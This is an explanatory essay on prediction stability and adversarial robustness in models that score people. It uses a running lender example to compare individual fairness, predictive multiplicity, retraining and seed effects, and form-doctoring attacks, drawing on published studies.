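# Prediction stability for similar individuals and adversarial robustness: two requirements and how they are tested

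## What a stable prediction is

Prediction stability is the requirement that a model's prediction about a person does not change without a relevant reason. Adversarial robustness is the requirement that a model's predictions hold when someone crafts an input to change them. Both apply to machine-learning models that score people. Lenders use such models to decide on credit, employers to sort job applications, and hospitals to select patients for extra care. Researchers use the word "robust" for either requirement, but the two differ in what varies between the predictions being compared and in whether someone caused that variation on purpose.

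### A lender and five comparisons

Suppose an online lender uses a model to score loan applications. The score is the estimated probability that the applicant will repay, based on details such as income, debts and years in the current job. The lender approves everyone who scores at or above a cut-off of 0.80. Ana scores 0.81 and gets the loan.

Ben's application matches Ana's except that Ben earns $200 a year less. Ben scores 0.79, and the lender says no. Whether near-identical people get near-identical predictions from one model is a question of stability across people. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned the idea into a formal condition, which the next section sets out. They asked that people who are similar for the task at hand receive similar treatment, with a public and contestable measure of who counts as similar. Ana and Ben show one difficulty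 straight away. Their scores are nearly the same and their decisions are opposite. Unless a lender gives everybody the same answer, a cut-off will separate some people who sit right next to each other, so any test of this kind has to state whether it compares scores or decisions. (Dwork and colleagues compare each person's chances of approval, which softens the problem.)

Next, suppose the lender trains its model twice. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model's scores fit the known outcomes of past loans. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) describes the usual procedure. Developers divide their records at random into training, validation and test data. They fit the model on the training data, choose its settings on the validation data, and hold back the test data to estimate how often the finished model will be wrong.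 Test accuracy is the share of test cases that the model gets right.

Training can also involve chance. Many algorithms start from random weights, which are determined by a random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator. Changing only the seed can produce a different model. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) distinguishes choices developers make for a known effect, choices they make out of habit, and arbitrary choices. The seed is its standard example of an arbitrary choice, since nobody can tell how a given seed will affect the model until training is over. If Ana scores 0.81 with one seed and 0.78 with another, her loan could depend on the seed. Stability across rebuilds concerns differences of this kind.

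Then the lender updates the model by adding the last quarter's loans to the records and training it again. Ana comes back with the same application and the lender turns her down. This is a question of stability over time, and it's harder to judge than a change of seed. The new loans may hold real evidence that people in Ana's position repay less often than the lender had thought, which would be a relevant reason for the change. Or retraining may have changed her prediction without any such reason. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) compared the people whose predictions differ across equally good models with those whose predictions change at an update. The first group often contained most of the second. This overlap suggests that the people affected by an update are often those on whom good models already disagreed, though it doesn't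 show that any particular change was arbitrary.

The lender's scores can also change slightly when it moves the same model to another machine, because computers keep a limited number of digits, and chips differ in how they round and in the order in which they add. *Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026) measured this effect on 69,370 Californian mortgage applications, among other records, varying only the arithmetic and keeping the model, the applications and the cut-off fixed. With a small language model as the scorer, a faster, less precise number format changed 23 decisions on one graphics processor and 21 on another, compared with a high-precision reference, while strict 32-bit arithmetic changed none.

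Every one of those changed decisions had a score close to the cut-off, because a decision can flip only if the rounding error is at least as large as the distance between the score and the cut-off. Ana, at 0.81, is therefore more exposed than somebody at 0.95, but flipping her decision would still take a rounding error far larger than these. The language model was also poor at assessing mortgages. A conventional neural network did much better, and one of its 69,370 decisions changed under the coarser format. For a lender, hardware alone looks like a small source of instability, at least while the weights stay the same. Moving a model to different hardware still belongs under stability over time, since nothing about Ana has changed.

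Finally, Carl would score 0.70 on an honest application. He tries out variations on the online form, moving a debt from one box to another and rounding up his years in the job, and submits the version that scores 0.82. His ability to repay has not changed. This is a matter of adversarial robustness, and Carl's form is an adversarial example, which is an input altered on purpose, within set limits, so that the model gets it wrong. Carl can edit his own form but perhaps not his file at the credit bureau, and he may or may not know how the model works. A claim of adversarial robustness therefore means little without a threat model, which is a statement of what an attacker knows, wants and can change.

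If Carl had paid off the debt, a higher score would have been the right response. Other cases are less clear. Freiesleben and Grote mention people who make small financial transactions to raise their credit score. The transactions are real, but they may have no bearing on whether the person will repay. Freiesleben and Grote call this gaming and classify it as a change in behaviour prompted by the model itself, separate from adversarial attacks. Distinguishing gaming from genuine improvement requires knowing which facts cause repayment and which merely accompany it, and a model that only learns patterns in past loans does not provide that knowledge.

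### Why equal accuracy leaves individuals open

When a lender has trained two equally accurate models, the choice between them may not affect its average results, but it does matter for Ana.

Say each model is wrong about 100 of 1,000 test applicants. If both are wrong about the same 100, they agree on everybody. If they are wrong about different people, they disagree on 200. With yes-or-no decisions, two models disagree exactly where one is right and the other wrong, which gives a simple formula:

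disagreement = error of model A + error of model B − 2 × (share of people both get wrong)

The accuracy of two models determines how many errors each makes, but not how many of those errors they share. Watson-Daniels and colleagues consider an update that raises accuracy from 90% to 91%. At best, the new model keeps every correct answer and fixes a few mistakes, so the decision changes for 1% of people. At worst, the two models make no errors on the same people, and the decision changes for 19%. When equally accurate models disagree about particular people, researchers call it predictive multiplicity. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, stress that it doesn't mean the developer has done anything wrong. As long as a model makes errors, another model could make about as many on different people.

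The arithmetic gives only a range, and measured disagreement between real models varies widely. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,000 models on medical images, in 20 groups of 50. Within a group, the models differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer. A statistical test found no significant difference in accuracy between 998 of the models and the best model in their group. Yet the share of images on which the 50 models did not all agree ranged from 1.2% in a group trained on blood cell images to 50% in a group trained on breast ultrasounds.

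The upper figure, 19%, needs careful interpretation. Models that are "statistically indistinguishable" are not necessarily equal. In one of the ultrasound groups, accuracy varied by up to 16%, and the test still could not rule out chance. An image also counts as unstable if just one model out of 50 disagrees with the rest. Because a 25 to 25 split means something very different for a patient than a 49 to 1 split, Frohnapfel and colleagues propose reporting the size of the minority for each person. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a study of models that estimate the risk of reoffending, also supports a cautious reading. Disagreement there depends on how far the models' predictions overlap, and even a large number of equally good models may disagree much less than a worst-case calculation suggests. The range from 1% to 19% is wide, and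 a lender can find out where its own models fall only by measuring them.

### Robustness of what, and to what

In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) offer a way to distinguish such claims. They discuss European rules that require certain AI systems to be "robust" without spelling out what that involves. They argue that the term is incomplete until one specifies which aspect of the system should stay stable (robustness of what) and which disturbances it should withstand (robustness to what).

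On the second point they follow the common division between adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberate manipulation, and natural robustness, which concerns disturbances that arise on their own. They compare two medical studies to show why the distinction matters. In one, researchers attacked a model that detects kidney cancer in tissue images, using six kinds of deliberately altered images. In the other, researchers trained a tuberculosis model on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on X-rays from the United States. Both groups could describe their results as measuring "robustness", but a hospital could learn little from either result about the danger the other study tested.

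The lender's five comparisons fit into the scheme as follows.

| Comparison | Of what: should hold steady | To what: may vary | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben, same model | The prediction, up to the small difference between them | Which of two similar people applies | Stability across people |
| Ana, two trainings | Ana's prediction | The random seed | Stability across rebuilds |
| Ana, before and after an update | Ana's prediction, unless relevant facts or evidence changed | The model version | Stability over time |
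| Ana, two machines | Ana's prediction | The chip's arithmetic | Stability over time |
| Carl, honest and doctored form | A correct decision about Carl | The form, within the limits of the threat model | Adversarial robustness |

Tamponi and colleagues treat disturbances as changes to the input, but Ana's application is identical in all three rows, so this table goes beyond what they had in mind. Freiesleben and Grote, on whose work they build, use a broader definition in which anything in the making or use of a model can vary, provided it comes before the thing that should hold steady. They also ask for a range of variation and a tolerance. For example, the seed may take any value, and the score may move by no more than 0.02. Every case within the range counts equally, so a single seed that moves the score by more than 0.02 makes the claim false.

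The other stretch matters more, because Tamponi and colleagues define robustness by performance, meaning how well the system does its task, and measure it with figures such as accuracy over a whole set of cases. In both of their medical examples, the researchers checked how well the model separated sick from healthy before and after the disturbance. Carl's row fits this definition, because a successful attack is an error and errors lower accuracy. Ana's rows do not fit it, because the lender's model can be 90% accurate both before and after retraining while up to a fifth of applicants switch between approval and rejection.

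Something similar happens in practice, on a smaller scale. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) reports on diffusion language models, which generate text by repeatedly refining a whole passage. Changes in graphics processor, number format and batch size (how many inputs the machine processes together) barely affected overall accuracy. But they changed which items the models got right, so a developer checking only accuracy would have missed the difference.

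Freiesleben and Grote allow individual predictions to be the thing that is held steady, so their terms can describe both requirements. But if a model is called "robust" without further detail, the claim may rest on evidence about accuracy alone, and Ana would learn nothing from it about her loan.

### What instability costs, and what stability leaves out

An applicant can live with a strict lender more easily than with an unpredictable one. Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument about hiring in *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals*. Job seekers whose results are consistent can see which kinds of application succeed and focus on those. Those on whom the models disagree see no pattern and can't plan. Model updates also make planning harder. Suppose the lender tells Ben that he would qualify if he cleared $500 of card debt. He clears it, but the lender then adopts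 a new model and the advice no longer holds. Ganesh and colleagues argue that this can happen even when the population of applicants hasn't changed, because the new model is just another of many equally good ones.

Consistency across lenders can also do harm. If every lender in a country buys the same model and it rejects Ben, he is rejected everywhere. The 2025 review by Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi therefore does not treat disagreement between models as bad in itself. Some deliberate randomness can keep the same people from being rejected by every lender. This is a good argument for variety among lenders, but a much weaker defence of a single lender whose decision about Ben depends on a random seed that nobody thought about.

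Stability also doesn't make a model good. A model that rejects everyone is perfectly stable, because Ana and Ben get the same answer, a change of chip makes no difference, and Carl can't change his result by falsifying his form. A model that approves everyone is just as stable and can even look accurate. About 90% of the mortgage applications in Zhang and Chu's test data had been successful, so approving every application would match about 90% of the recorded decisions. Dwork and colleagues point out that giving everyone the same outcome always satisfies their condition. They therefore require usefulness separately, as a loss that the lender tries to minimize while satisfying the condition.

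Less extreme models can also be stable and wrong. In the study by Lockfisch and colleagues, all 50 models in a group gave the same incorrect diagnosis for some images. A hospital that compares models can pass a case to a doctor when they disagree, but it gets no such warning when every model makes the same mistake.

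## What the definitions imply: theory

The formulas for individual fairness and adversarial robustness look almost alike because both limit how much a model's output may change when its input changes. They differ in who chooses the distance measure, which inputs they compare, and whether the formula includes the correct answer.

### Two conditions in symbols

Individual fairness is the usual name for the condition that Dwork and colleagues proposed for stability across people. Let x and x′ be two people, and let M(x) be the model's output for x, given as chances such as 81% approve and 19% reject. Let d be the similarity metric, a rule that gives the distance between two people for the task at hand, and let D measure the distance between two outputs. A model is individually fair if, for every pair of people,

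D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′)

In words, the distance between two people's outputs is never greater than the distance between the people. This bound is a Lipschitz condition. Later work, including the review *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), often multiplies the distance between people by a constant L, which sets how much outputs may differ per unit of difference in input. For yes-or-no outcomes, the simplest choice of D is the difference between two chances of approval. On that measure, chances of 0.1% and 1.1% are practically the same. Dwork and colleagues also offer a measure based on ratios, which reflects the fact that one chance is eleven times the other.

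For adversarial robustness, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, start from the correct answer. At its broadest, the term adversarial example sets no limit on the alteration, and any input made to draw a wrong answer counts. Testers rarely know the correct answer for every altered input, so researchers mostly use a narrower version. They take an input x with a known correct label y and let an attacker add any change Δ up to a size ε. The model f is robust at x if

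f(x + Δ) = y for every Δ with ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε

The robust error is the share of test inputs that the model gets wrong under at least one perturbation of size ε or less. When ε is zero, this is the ordinary test error. Increasing ε only adds perturbations, so a model's robust error is never lower than its ordinary error.

Castiglione, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *fAux*, a paper that presents a test for individual fairness, put the two conditions next to each other in an appendix and call them nearly identical. In their version both have the same form:

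if distance(x, x′) ≤ ε, then distance(f(x), f(x′)) < δ

For robustness, x is one given input and x′ is any of its neighbours. For individual fairness, both can be anybody. (Their formulas join the two halves with "and", which read literally would require all inputs to be close together. An implication must be what they mean.)

The match depends on two simplifications. First, the fairness definition uses a fixed tolerance δ instead of the proportional bound, so two people who are almost indistinguishable may differ in score by as much as two people a full ε apart. The survey *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) lists the two forms as separate definitions. Second, the robustness definition omits the correct label y, so a model that gives the same wrong answer all around x passes. Castiglione and colleagues add that the robustness test checks for vulnerability to anomalous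 inputs, while the fairness test checks for sensitivity to protected attributes such as sex.

In their full forms the conditions differ on five points.

| | Individual fairness | Adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the distance | Ideally an outsider, such as a regulator | Whoever writes the threat model |
| Where the bound applies | To all pairs, in proportion to their distance | Inside a ball of fixed size around each test input |
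| Does the correct answer matter? | No | Yes |
| Who causes the difference | Nobody: two people simply differ | An attacker |
| Which features may differ | Any, including sex or race | Those the attacker can edit |

Dwork and colleagues want an outsider to set the metric because they do not trust the company doing the classifying. They expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose one. In research on images, by contrast, researchers usually choose a standard mathematical norm, such as the largest change to any single pixel, because it is easy to compute.

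The two conditions also cover different kinds of input. Dwork and colleagues define the condition on similar individuals over real people, and explicitly not over every possible way of filling in the form. An attacker may submit an application that doesn't describe a real person.

### The income example

Take a model with one input, yearly income in thousands of dollars. It first computes a number called the logit,

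logit = 0.04 × income − 1.6

and then turns this into a score between 0 and 1 with the logistic formula, score = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)). The logistic curve is never steeper than 1/4, so another $1,000 raises the score by at most 0.04 × 1/4 = 0.01. If a regulator sets the distance between two applicants at 0.01 for every $1,000 between their incomes, the scores satisfy the Lipschitz condition for every pair.

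Two applicants with incomes of 39.9 and 40.1 have logits of −0.004 and 0.004 and scores of about 0.499 and 0.501. The scores differ by slightly less than 0.002, which is the bound for a gap of $200. Ana and Ben, the applicants in the previous section, were also $200 apart, but their scores differed by 0.02. Under this regulator's metric, that difference is ten times the bound, so their lender's model violates the condition even before any cut-off is applied.

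The same bound limits what an attacker can gain. An applicant who earns $30,000 scores 0.401, which is 0.099 below the 0.5 cut-off. Since $1,000 moves the score by at most 0.01, the applicant would have to overstate income by at least about $9,900 to win approval (the exact amount needed is $10,000). This guarantee is a certificate, a proof that no input within a stated set changes the prediction by more than a stated amount. For the applicant who earns $39,900, the certificate covers overstatements of only up to about $100. Yeom and Fredrikson (2020), in *Individual Fairness Revisited*, similarly note that individual fairness puts the same constraint on every point, while the usual robustness certificate varies in size between inputs.

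Here the fairness condition provides some robustness because both requirements use the same distance on the same feature. This robustness applies to scores, and it gives an applicant near the cut-off almost no protection against a changed decision.

### Why a yes-or-no rule cannot satisfy the condition

With a cut-off of 0.5, the applicant on $39,900 gets a no and the applicant on $40,100 gets a yes. If a no counts as 0 and a yes as 1, the decisions differ by 1, which is 500 times what the metric allows.

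Any fixed rule that approves some applicants and rejects others breaks the condition, wherever the cut-off is. Suppose a rule rejects applicant a and approves applicant b, and that every blend of their details is a possible application. If we move from a to b in n equal steps, the decision must switch between two consecutive steps. Those two applications are only d(a, b)/n apart, but their decisions differ by 1. For any constant L, a large enough n makes that distance less than 1/L, which violates the condition.

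The argument needs inputs without gaps and a distance that shrinks to zero as two applications converge. Real records do have gaps, so a lender might hope for a score that keeps everybody well away from the cut-off. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) finds that such a score would itself break the condition, because it must jump from one side of the cut-off to the other.

One response is to apply the condition only to the scores, not to the decision. This works well when the score determines something gradual, such as an interest rate or a credit limit. When the lender must approve or refuse a loan, the guarantee covers Ben's score but not whether he gets the loan.

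The other response is to randomise, which is why Dwork and colleagues work with probabilities. Suppose the lender approves Ana with probability 0.81 and Ben with probability 0.79. Although their chances differ by just 0.02, if the lender makes a separate random draw for each of them, one gets the loan and the other doesn't about 32% of the time (0.81 × 0.21 + 0.19 × 0.79).

The lender does much better by picking one random cut-off between 0 and 1 and applying it to everyone. Ana and Ben then get different decisions only if the cut-off falls between 0.79 and 0.81, which has a probability of 2%. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, prove that this method fully preserves the scores' fairness and that no method preserves more. They also prove that choosing at random from a finite set of fixed rules can't fully preserve it. If there are k rules, and at least one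 approves some applicants and rejects others, then some pair of arbitrarily similar applicants gets different decisions with a probability of roughly 1/k or more (1% for 100 possible cut-offs).

If the lender makes a fresh random draw for each application, an applicant with a 30% chance of approval can apply ten times and have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. As Wu and colleagues note, randomised models are weak against repeated attacks for this reason, so randomising to improve fairness can reduce robustness. Drawing the cut-off once and keeping it prevents this, but the number of approvals then depends on a single draw, and the lender ends up with an ordinary fixed cut-off with people right on either side of it. Wu and colleagues offer a compromise that sorts applicants into random buckets, so that similar people usually share one, and gives each bucket its own cut-off. In their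 worked example, there is a probability of at least 3/4 that at least 76% of pairs within a distance of 0.05 get the same decision, which still allows nearly a quarter of similar pairs to get different decisions.

A lender can draw the cut-off at random from only part of the range. If it is drawn uniformly between 0.4 and 0.6, the applicants on $39,900 and $40,100 have approval chances of 49.5% and 50.5%, while everyone below 0.4 is rejected and everyone above 0.6 is approved. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (Zuo and Khalili, 2026) analyses random cut-offs for applicants who can raise their scores at a cost. Under a fixed cut-off, people slightly below it pay to reach it, so the break between approval and rejection moves down to the score at which paying stops being worthwhile. Someone just above that score pays the full cost of reaching the cut-off and is approved, while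 someone just below it pays nothing and is rejected. Zuo and Khalili prove that a random cut-off removes the breaks in both payment and approval if its probability is not too concentrated anywhere.

They tested the idea on two datasets, measuring accuracy with the F1 score, which combines wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections into one number between 0 and 1. On 5,000 simulated applicants drawn from the distribution of American credit scores, F1 fell only from 0.986 to 0.975 under the tightest limit. The largest ratio of the difference in two applicants' outcomes to the distance between them fell from 4.4 to 0.1. In theory a fixed cut-off makes this ratio unbounded, but it was finite here because no two people in a finite sample are arbitrarily close together. On 18,692 law students, where the outcome was passing the bar exam, F1 fell from 0.680 to 0.587 under the loosest limit and to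 0.545 under the tightest.

Part of that contrast probably comes from the units. The tightest limit spreads the cut-off over at least ten points of credit score in one case and at least 3.3 units of law school grade average in the other. The second range probably covers most of the class. The loss from randomising seems to depend mainly on how many people fall within the range.

### Neither requirement implies the other

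Two toy models are enough to separate the requirements.

The first classifier approves every man, rejects every woman, and ignores income. If the threat model lets applicants misstate only their income, no attack can change a decision. Yet any man and woman with otherwise identical applications form a discriminatory pair, meaning two inputs that differ only in a protected attribute and get different decisions. A version of individual fairness that compares each person with a hypothetical, otherwise identical person of the other sex would detect this, and *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* treats that version as a special case of the Lipschitz condition.

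If the labels are correct, robust error counts every creditworthy woman the model rejects. But if the labels record loan officers' past decisions, and the officers also rejected these women, the model's robust error is zero.

The other model approves anyone who enters "pharmacist" as a job title and rejects anyone who enters "pharmacy assistant". Suppose a regulator judges the two jobs to be very different with respect to loan repayment and sets the distance between people in different jobs at 1 and between people in the same job at 0. Every pair then satisfies the condition. (Job titles have no values in between, so the argument about small steps doesn't apply.) But a pharmacy assistant can get the loan by changing a word or two on the form, because the regulator's metric is based on the job a person holds and the model's decision is based on the job title entered.

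To make this model robust, the lender could ignore job titles, but it would lose information that the regulator accepted as relevant. It could instead keep the model as it is and ask for proof of employment, so that an attacker can't change the title.

The conditions also don't guarantee stability across rebuilds, since each one describes a single model. Suppose the lender retrains the income model and the constant changes from −1.6 to −1.7. Both versions satisfy the Lipschitz condition with the same bound of 0.01 per $1,000. With a cut-off at 0.5, the original approves applicants from $40,000 upwards and the new one from $42,500, so an applicant who earns $41,000 scores 0.510 with the original and 0.485 with the new one. In the extreme case, one model approves everybody and another rejects everybody, yet both are perfectly fair by the Lipschitz condition.

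Robustness loosely limits how often two models can disagree, because it is measured against the correct label, and two models that are rarely wrong can't disagree often. But ordinary accuracy sets the same kind of limit, and that limit leaves plenty of room for predictive multiplicity.

### Who decides that two people are similar

The pharmacist rule passed because a regulator had assigned a large distance between two jobs, and it would have failed if that distance had been small. Critics of individual fairness therefore argue that the choice of distances settles the moral question before the condition is applied.

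*What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) gives the fullest version of the objection. To say how similar two applicants are, somebody must first decide which of their features it is fair to count. That decision is a judgement about fairness, so using the condition to define fairness is circular. *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) makes the same objection and calls the principle of consistency empty until someone supplies a substantive idea of fairness. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) adds that people disagree about what makes two people similar, and that measuring similarity would be hard even if they agreed.

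The difficulty arises in lending, for example. If race counts towards the distance between applicants, a lender can give different decisions to applicants who differ only in race and still meet the requirement. If race doesn't count, the regulator still has to decide whether postcodes, which correlate with race, should count, and how much correlation is too much.

Dwork and colleagues anticipated much of this criticism, and they call the availability of a metric one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They argue that lenders and universities already use metrics, such as credit scores and combinations of grades and test results. They also want the metric published, so that a bank could no longer hide the judgement inside a model. This is a good answer to the complaint that the judgement is hidden, but it doesn't answer the complaint about circularity.

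They also suggest that machine learning could build part of the metric by finding the features that best predict repayment. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, replies that this relies on another predictive model, whose fairness then needs checking. Checking it with the same condition would require yet another metric, and so on without end. Equally accurate models can also rely on different features and so produce very different metrics, and accuracy gives no reason to prefer one of them.

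Other researchers would base the metric on people's judgments. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019) proposes to approximate it by asking a qualified and fair-minded "human fairness arbiter" a limited number of questions that compare others with a few representative individuals. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) learns a metric from questions of the form "is person i more similar to j or to k?", but still describes learning the metric as a barrier to practical use. Fleisher worries that if the people who answer share a prejudice, the metric will reflect it, and asking more of them won't help. Yeom and Fredrikson instead derive a metric from the finished model so that people can judge whether it is reasonable, which is easier than inventing one but still requires human judgment.

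Fleisher also raises the possibility that no metric exists for some tasks. If two moral considerations have no common measure, they can't be combined into a single number for how different two people are.

Eva would compare groups instead of using distances between individuals. She would require the gap between two groups' average scores to match the gap between their actual rates of, say, default. These rates are observable, at least in principle, so nobody has to decide how similar two particular people are. But the averages stay the same if a model swaps the scores of a strong and a weak applicant within one group. Eva accepts this and answers that other group measures would detect many such swaps. They might if the swaps were numerous, but a group average does not protect a single applicant in Ben's position.

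The objection succeeds against individual fairness as a definition of fairness, and Fleisher's conclusion that it is one tool among several seems about right. Individual fairness still works as a consistency check, as long as anyone who reports that a model passed also reports the metric used.

### Ignoring a change that should matter

Adversarial robustness has the same problem with distances. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the task if inputs with the same correct answer are always closer to each other than inputs with different correct answers. They prove that building an aligned distance is as hard as solving the whole task, because anyone who had one could label a new input correctly by finding the nearest labeled example, given at least one example of each kind. In practice, researchers use distances that are not aligned, and then no choice of ε is safe. If ε is too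 small, harmless changes outside the ball can still flip the model's answer. If it's too large, the ball contains inputs whose correct answer is different, and a "robust" model gets those wrong.

Tramèr and colleagues call inputs of that kind invariance adversarial examples. The attacker makes a small change that alters the correct answer, but the model's answer stays the same. The researchers made such examples from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, for instance by changing just 20 pixels to turn a 3 into a 5. They asked 40 people to label the altered images, then compared the models' answers with the people's labels.

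One of the models had a proven accuracy of 87% under any change of up to 0.4 in each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1. On 100 images that a program had altered within this limit, the model gave the original label for 96% but agreed with the human labels for only 63%. On 50 images that one of the researchers had altered by hand, it agreed with the human labels for 12%. The proof was valid, but it guaranteed that the model's answer would stay the same, and for many of these images that answer was no longer correct.

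Defences tended to make networks agree with people less often. When changing only a few pixels had led people to see a new digit, an undefended network agreed with them on 80% of the images, while the five defended models agreed on between 27% and 58%. Ordinary testing on MNIST would not reveal this, because its digits are clean and centred, with few borderline cases. Training on rotated and shifted digits helped somewhat, but models also trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended one.

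These percentages are for tiny images from 2020 and don't carry over to loans, but the reasoning does. An extra $3,000 of debt may be trivial for one applicant and ruinous for another, so a test that requires the same decision after any $3,000 change will be wrong for one of them. If Carl, who doctored his form in the previous section, really pays off his debt, a model that is unaffected by any edit to the debt box can't give him a better decision.

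Individual fairness permits the same error, since it only limits how much a model's scores may differ between people. A strict enough metric makes the error unavoidable. If the regulator allowed a difference of 0.001 per $1,000 instead of 0.01, the scores of applicants with incomes of $20,000 and $120,000 could differ by at most 0.1, but the income model gives them 0.31 and 0.96.

Eva states the missing half as an inverse condition, D(M(x), M(x′)) ≥ d(x, x′), which requires dissimilar people to receive dissimilar predictions, and considers it at least as compelling as the original. His example is a court that predicts similar rates of reoffending for men and women when women reoffend much less. If both conditions hold, the gap between any two people's scores must equal the distance between them. Anyone who knew the distances and the lowest-scoring person's score could then work out everyone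 else's score, so a regulator who could specify the metric would not need the lender's model.

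## Retraining experiments: the same person, a model built again

In a retraining experiment, researchers set aside a group of people as test cases, train dozens or hundreds of models by the same procedure, and count how often the models disagree about each person. This measures how stable a person's prediction is when the model is retrained, which neither individual fairness nor adversarial robustness guarantees.

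Researchers can get a different model from the same procedure by changing the random seed while keeping the same training data, or by changing the data. They can seldom collect a second set of loans or patients, so they usually change the data with the bootstrap. This method draws records at random from the existing training set and puts each one back before the next draw, so the new set repeats some records and omits others.

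### Ten models, five applicants

Suppose the lender trains ten models, each on its own bootstrap sample, and uses each one to make predictions for five applicants, including Ana and Ben.

| Applicant | Approve | Reject | Self-consistency | Conflict ratio | Decision flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Emil | 9 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| Ana | 7 | 3 | 0.53 | 0.3 | 0.47 |
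| Ben | 5 | 5 | 0.44 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| Farah | 0 | 10 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Self-consistency comes from Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*. It is the chance that two of the models, picked at random, agree about a person. If B₁ of B models approve and B₀ reject,

self-consistency = 1 − 2 × B₀ × B₁ / (B × (B − 1))

For Ana this gives 1 − 2 × 3 × 7 / 90, or 0.53. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Miller and Blume, 2026) uses the decision flip rate, which is the share of pairs of models that disagree. Ana's three rejecting and seven approving models form 21 such pairs out of 45, or 0.47, so the flip rate is one minus self-consistency. Frohnapfel and colleagues use the conflict ratio, which is the size of the minority.

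Ambiguity is the share of people in the whole group about whom at least one model disagrees with the others. Here those people are Emil, Ana and Ben, so ambiguity is 60%. Frohnapfel and colleagues also propose a stricter version that counts only people whose conflict ratio exceeds some threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, Emil is no longer counted and the figure is 40%. The average flip rate over all five applicants is 24%. All three figures describe the same ten models. As the lender trains more models, ambiguity can rise but not fall.

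None of these measures uses the true outcome, so Farah's perfect self-consistency doesn't show that the ten models are right.

### Where the experiments came from

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman described how models can fit the same data about equally well yet explain it differently. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film whose witnesses contradict one another. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019) shifted attention from explanations to predictions and coined the term predictive multiplicity. In their smallest example, 100 people fall into four groups of 25, and each of four simple models gets a different group wrong. Every model is 75% accurate, but any two disagree about 50 people, and nobody gets the same prediction from all four.

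Marx and colleagues used an exact search instead of retraining. For each person in a dataset, they looked for a model that reverses that person's prediction while staying almost as accurate as the best one. In COMPAS, a much-studied set of American records on reoffending, they found such a model for 44% of people when they allowed a 1% loss in accuracy. The single model that differed most from the best one changed over 17% of predictions. These figures cover every model of the chosen type, including some that no ordinary training run would produce.

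Other researchers looked at smaller disturbances. According to *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints* (2022), Black and Fredrikson's work on "leave-one-out unfairness" (2021) formalised how stable a model is when a single record is added to or removed from the training data. Riley and Collins (2023) proposed bootstrapping clinical models to expose unstable predictions and, according to Lockfisch and colleagues, recommended at least 200 models.

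Cooper and colleagues applied the bootstrap to the standard datasets of fairness research, usually with 101 models each. With random forests (models that combine many decision trees) on COMPAS, about half of the test cases had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter were close to 0.5, like Ben's. On an older census dataset, most cases were above 0.9, but predictions were less consistent for men than for women.

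### Seeds, samples and luck

Miller and Blume separated the effect of the seed from the effect of the data. They simulated patients whose true risk they knew, trained each type of model 100 times, and scored the same 10,000 test patients every time. Each model got new training data in one condition, while only the seed changed in the other. All the models had accuracies between 72% and 74%, so a hospital comparing them on accuracy would have had little reason to prefer one.

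The table gives the width, in percentage points, of the range that holds the middle 95% of a patient's scores, for patients whose true risk was between 40% and 50%.

| Model | New data, 500 records | New data, 5,000 records | New seed only, 500 records | New seed only, 5,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, deterministic training | 26.0 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, random training | 24.0 | 11.4 | 8.3 | 10.5 |
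| Two-layer neural network | 49.1 | 15.4 | 13.7 | 9.3 |

With 500 records, the network's score for the same patient could fall almost anywhere in a 49-point range, depending on who was in the training data. Scores from logistic regression, a simpler model with six adjustable numbers against the network's 33,841, moved about half as much. The usual training method for logistic regression always produces the same result from the same data, so the seed made no difference. But when Miller and Blume trained it with stochastic gradient descent, which works through the records in random batches, the seed did change its scores, and with 5,000 records it changed them slightly more than it changed the network's. Some of the seed effect therefore comes from the training method and would not go away with a simpler model.

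Miller and Blume describe the seed's effect on flexible models as comparable to that of resampling the entire dataset. Their numbers support this only loosely. For the two-layer network, the range from changing the seed was 28% of the range from resampling with 500 records and 60% with 5,000. The percentage rose mainly because the extra data shrank the resampling range.

More training data did not reliably reduce flips caused by the seed. Among patients with a true risk of 50% to 60%, near the cut-off, two networks trained on fresh data disagreed 40% of the time with 500 records and 17% with 5,000. Two networks that differed only in their seed disagreed 8% of the time with 500 records and 11% with 5,000. Almost no decisions changed for patients far from the cut-off.

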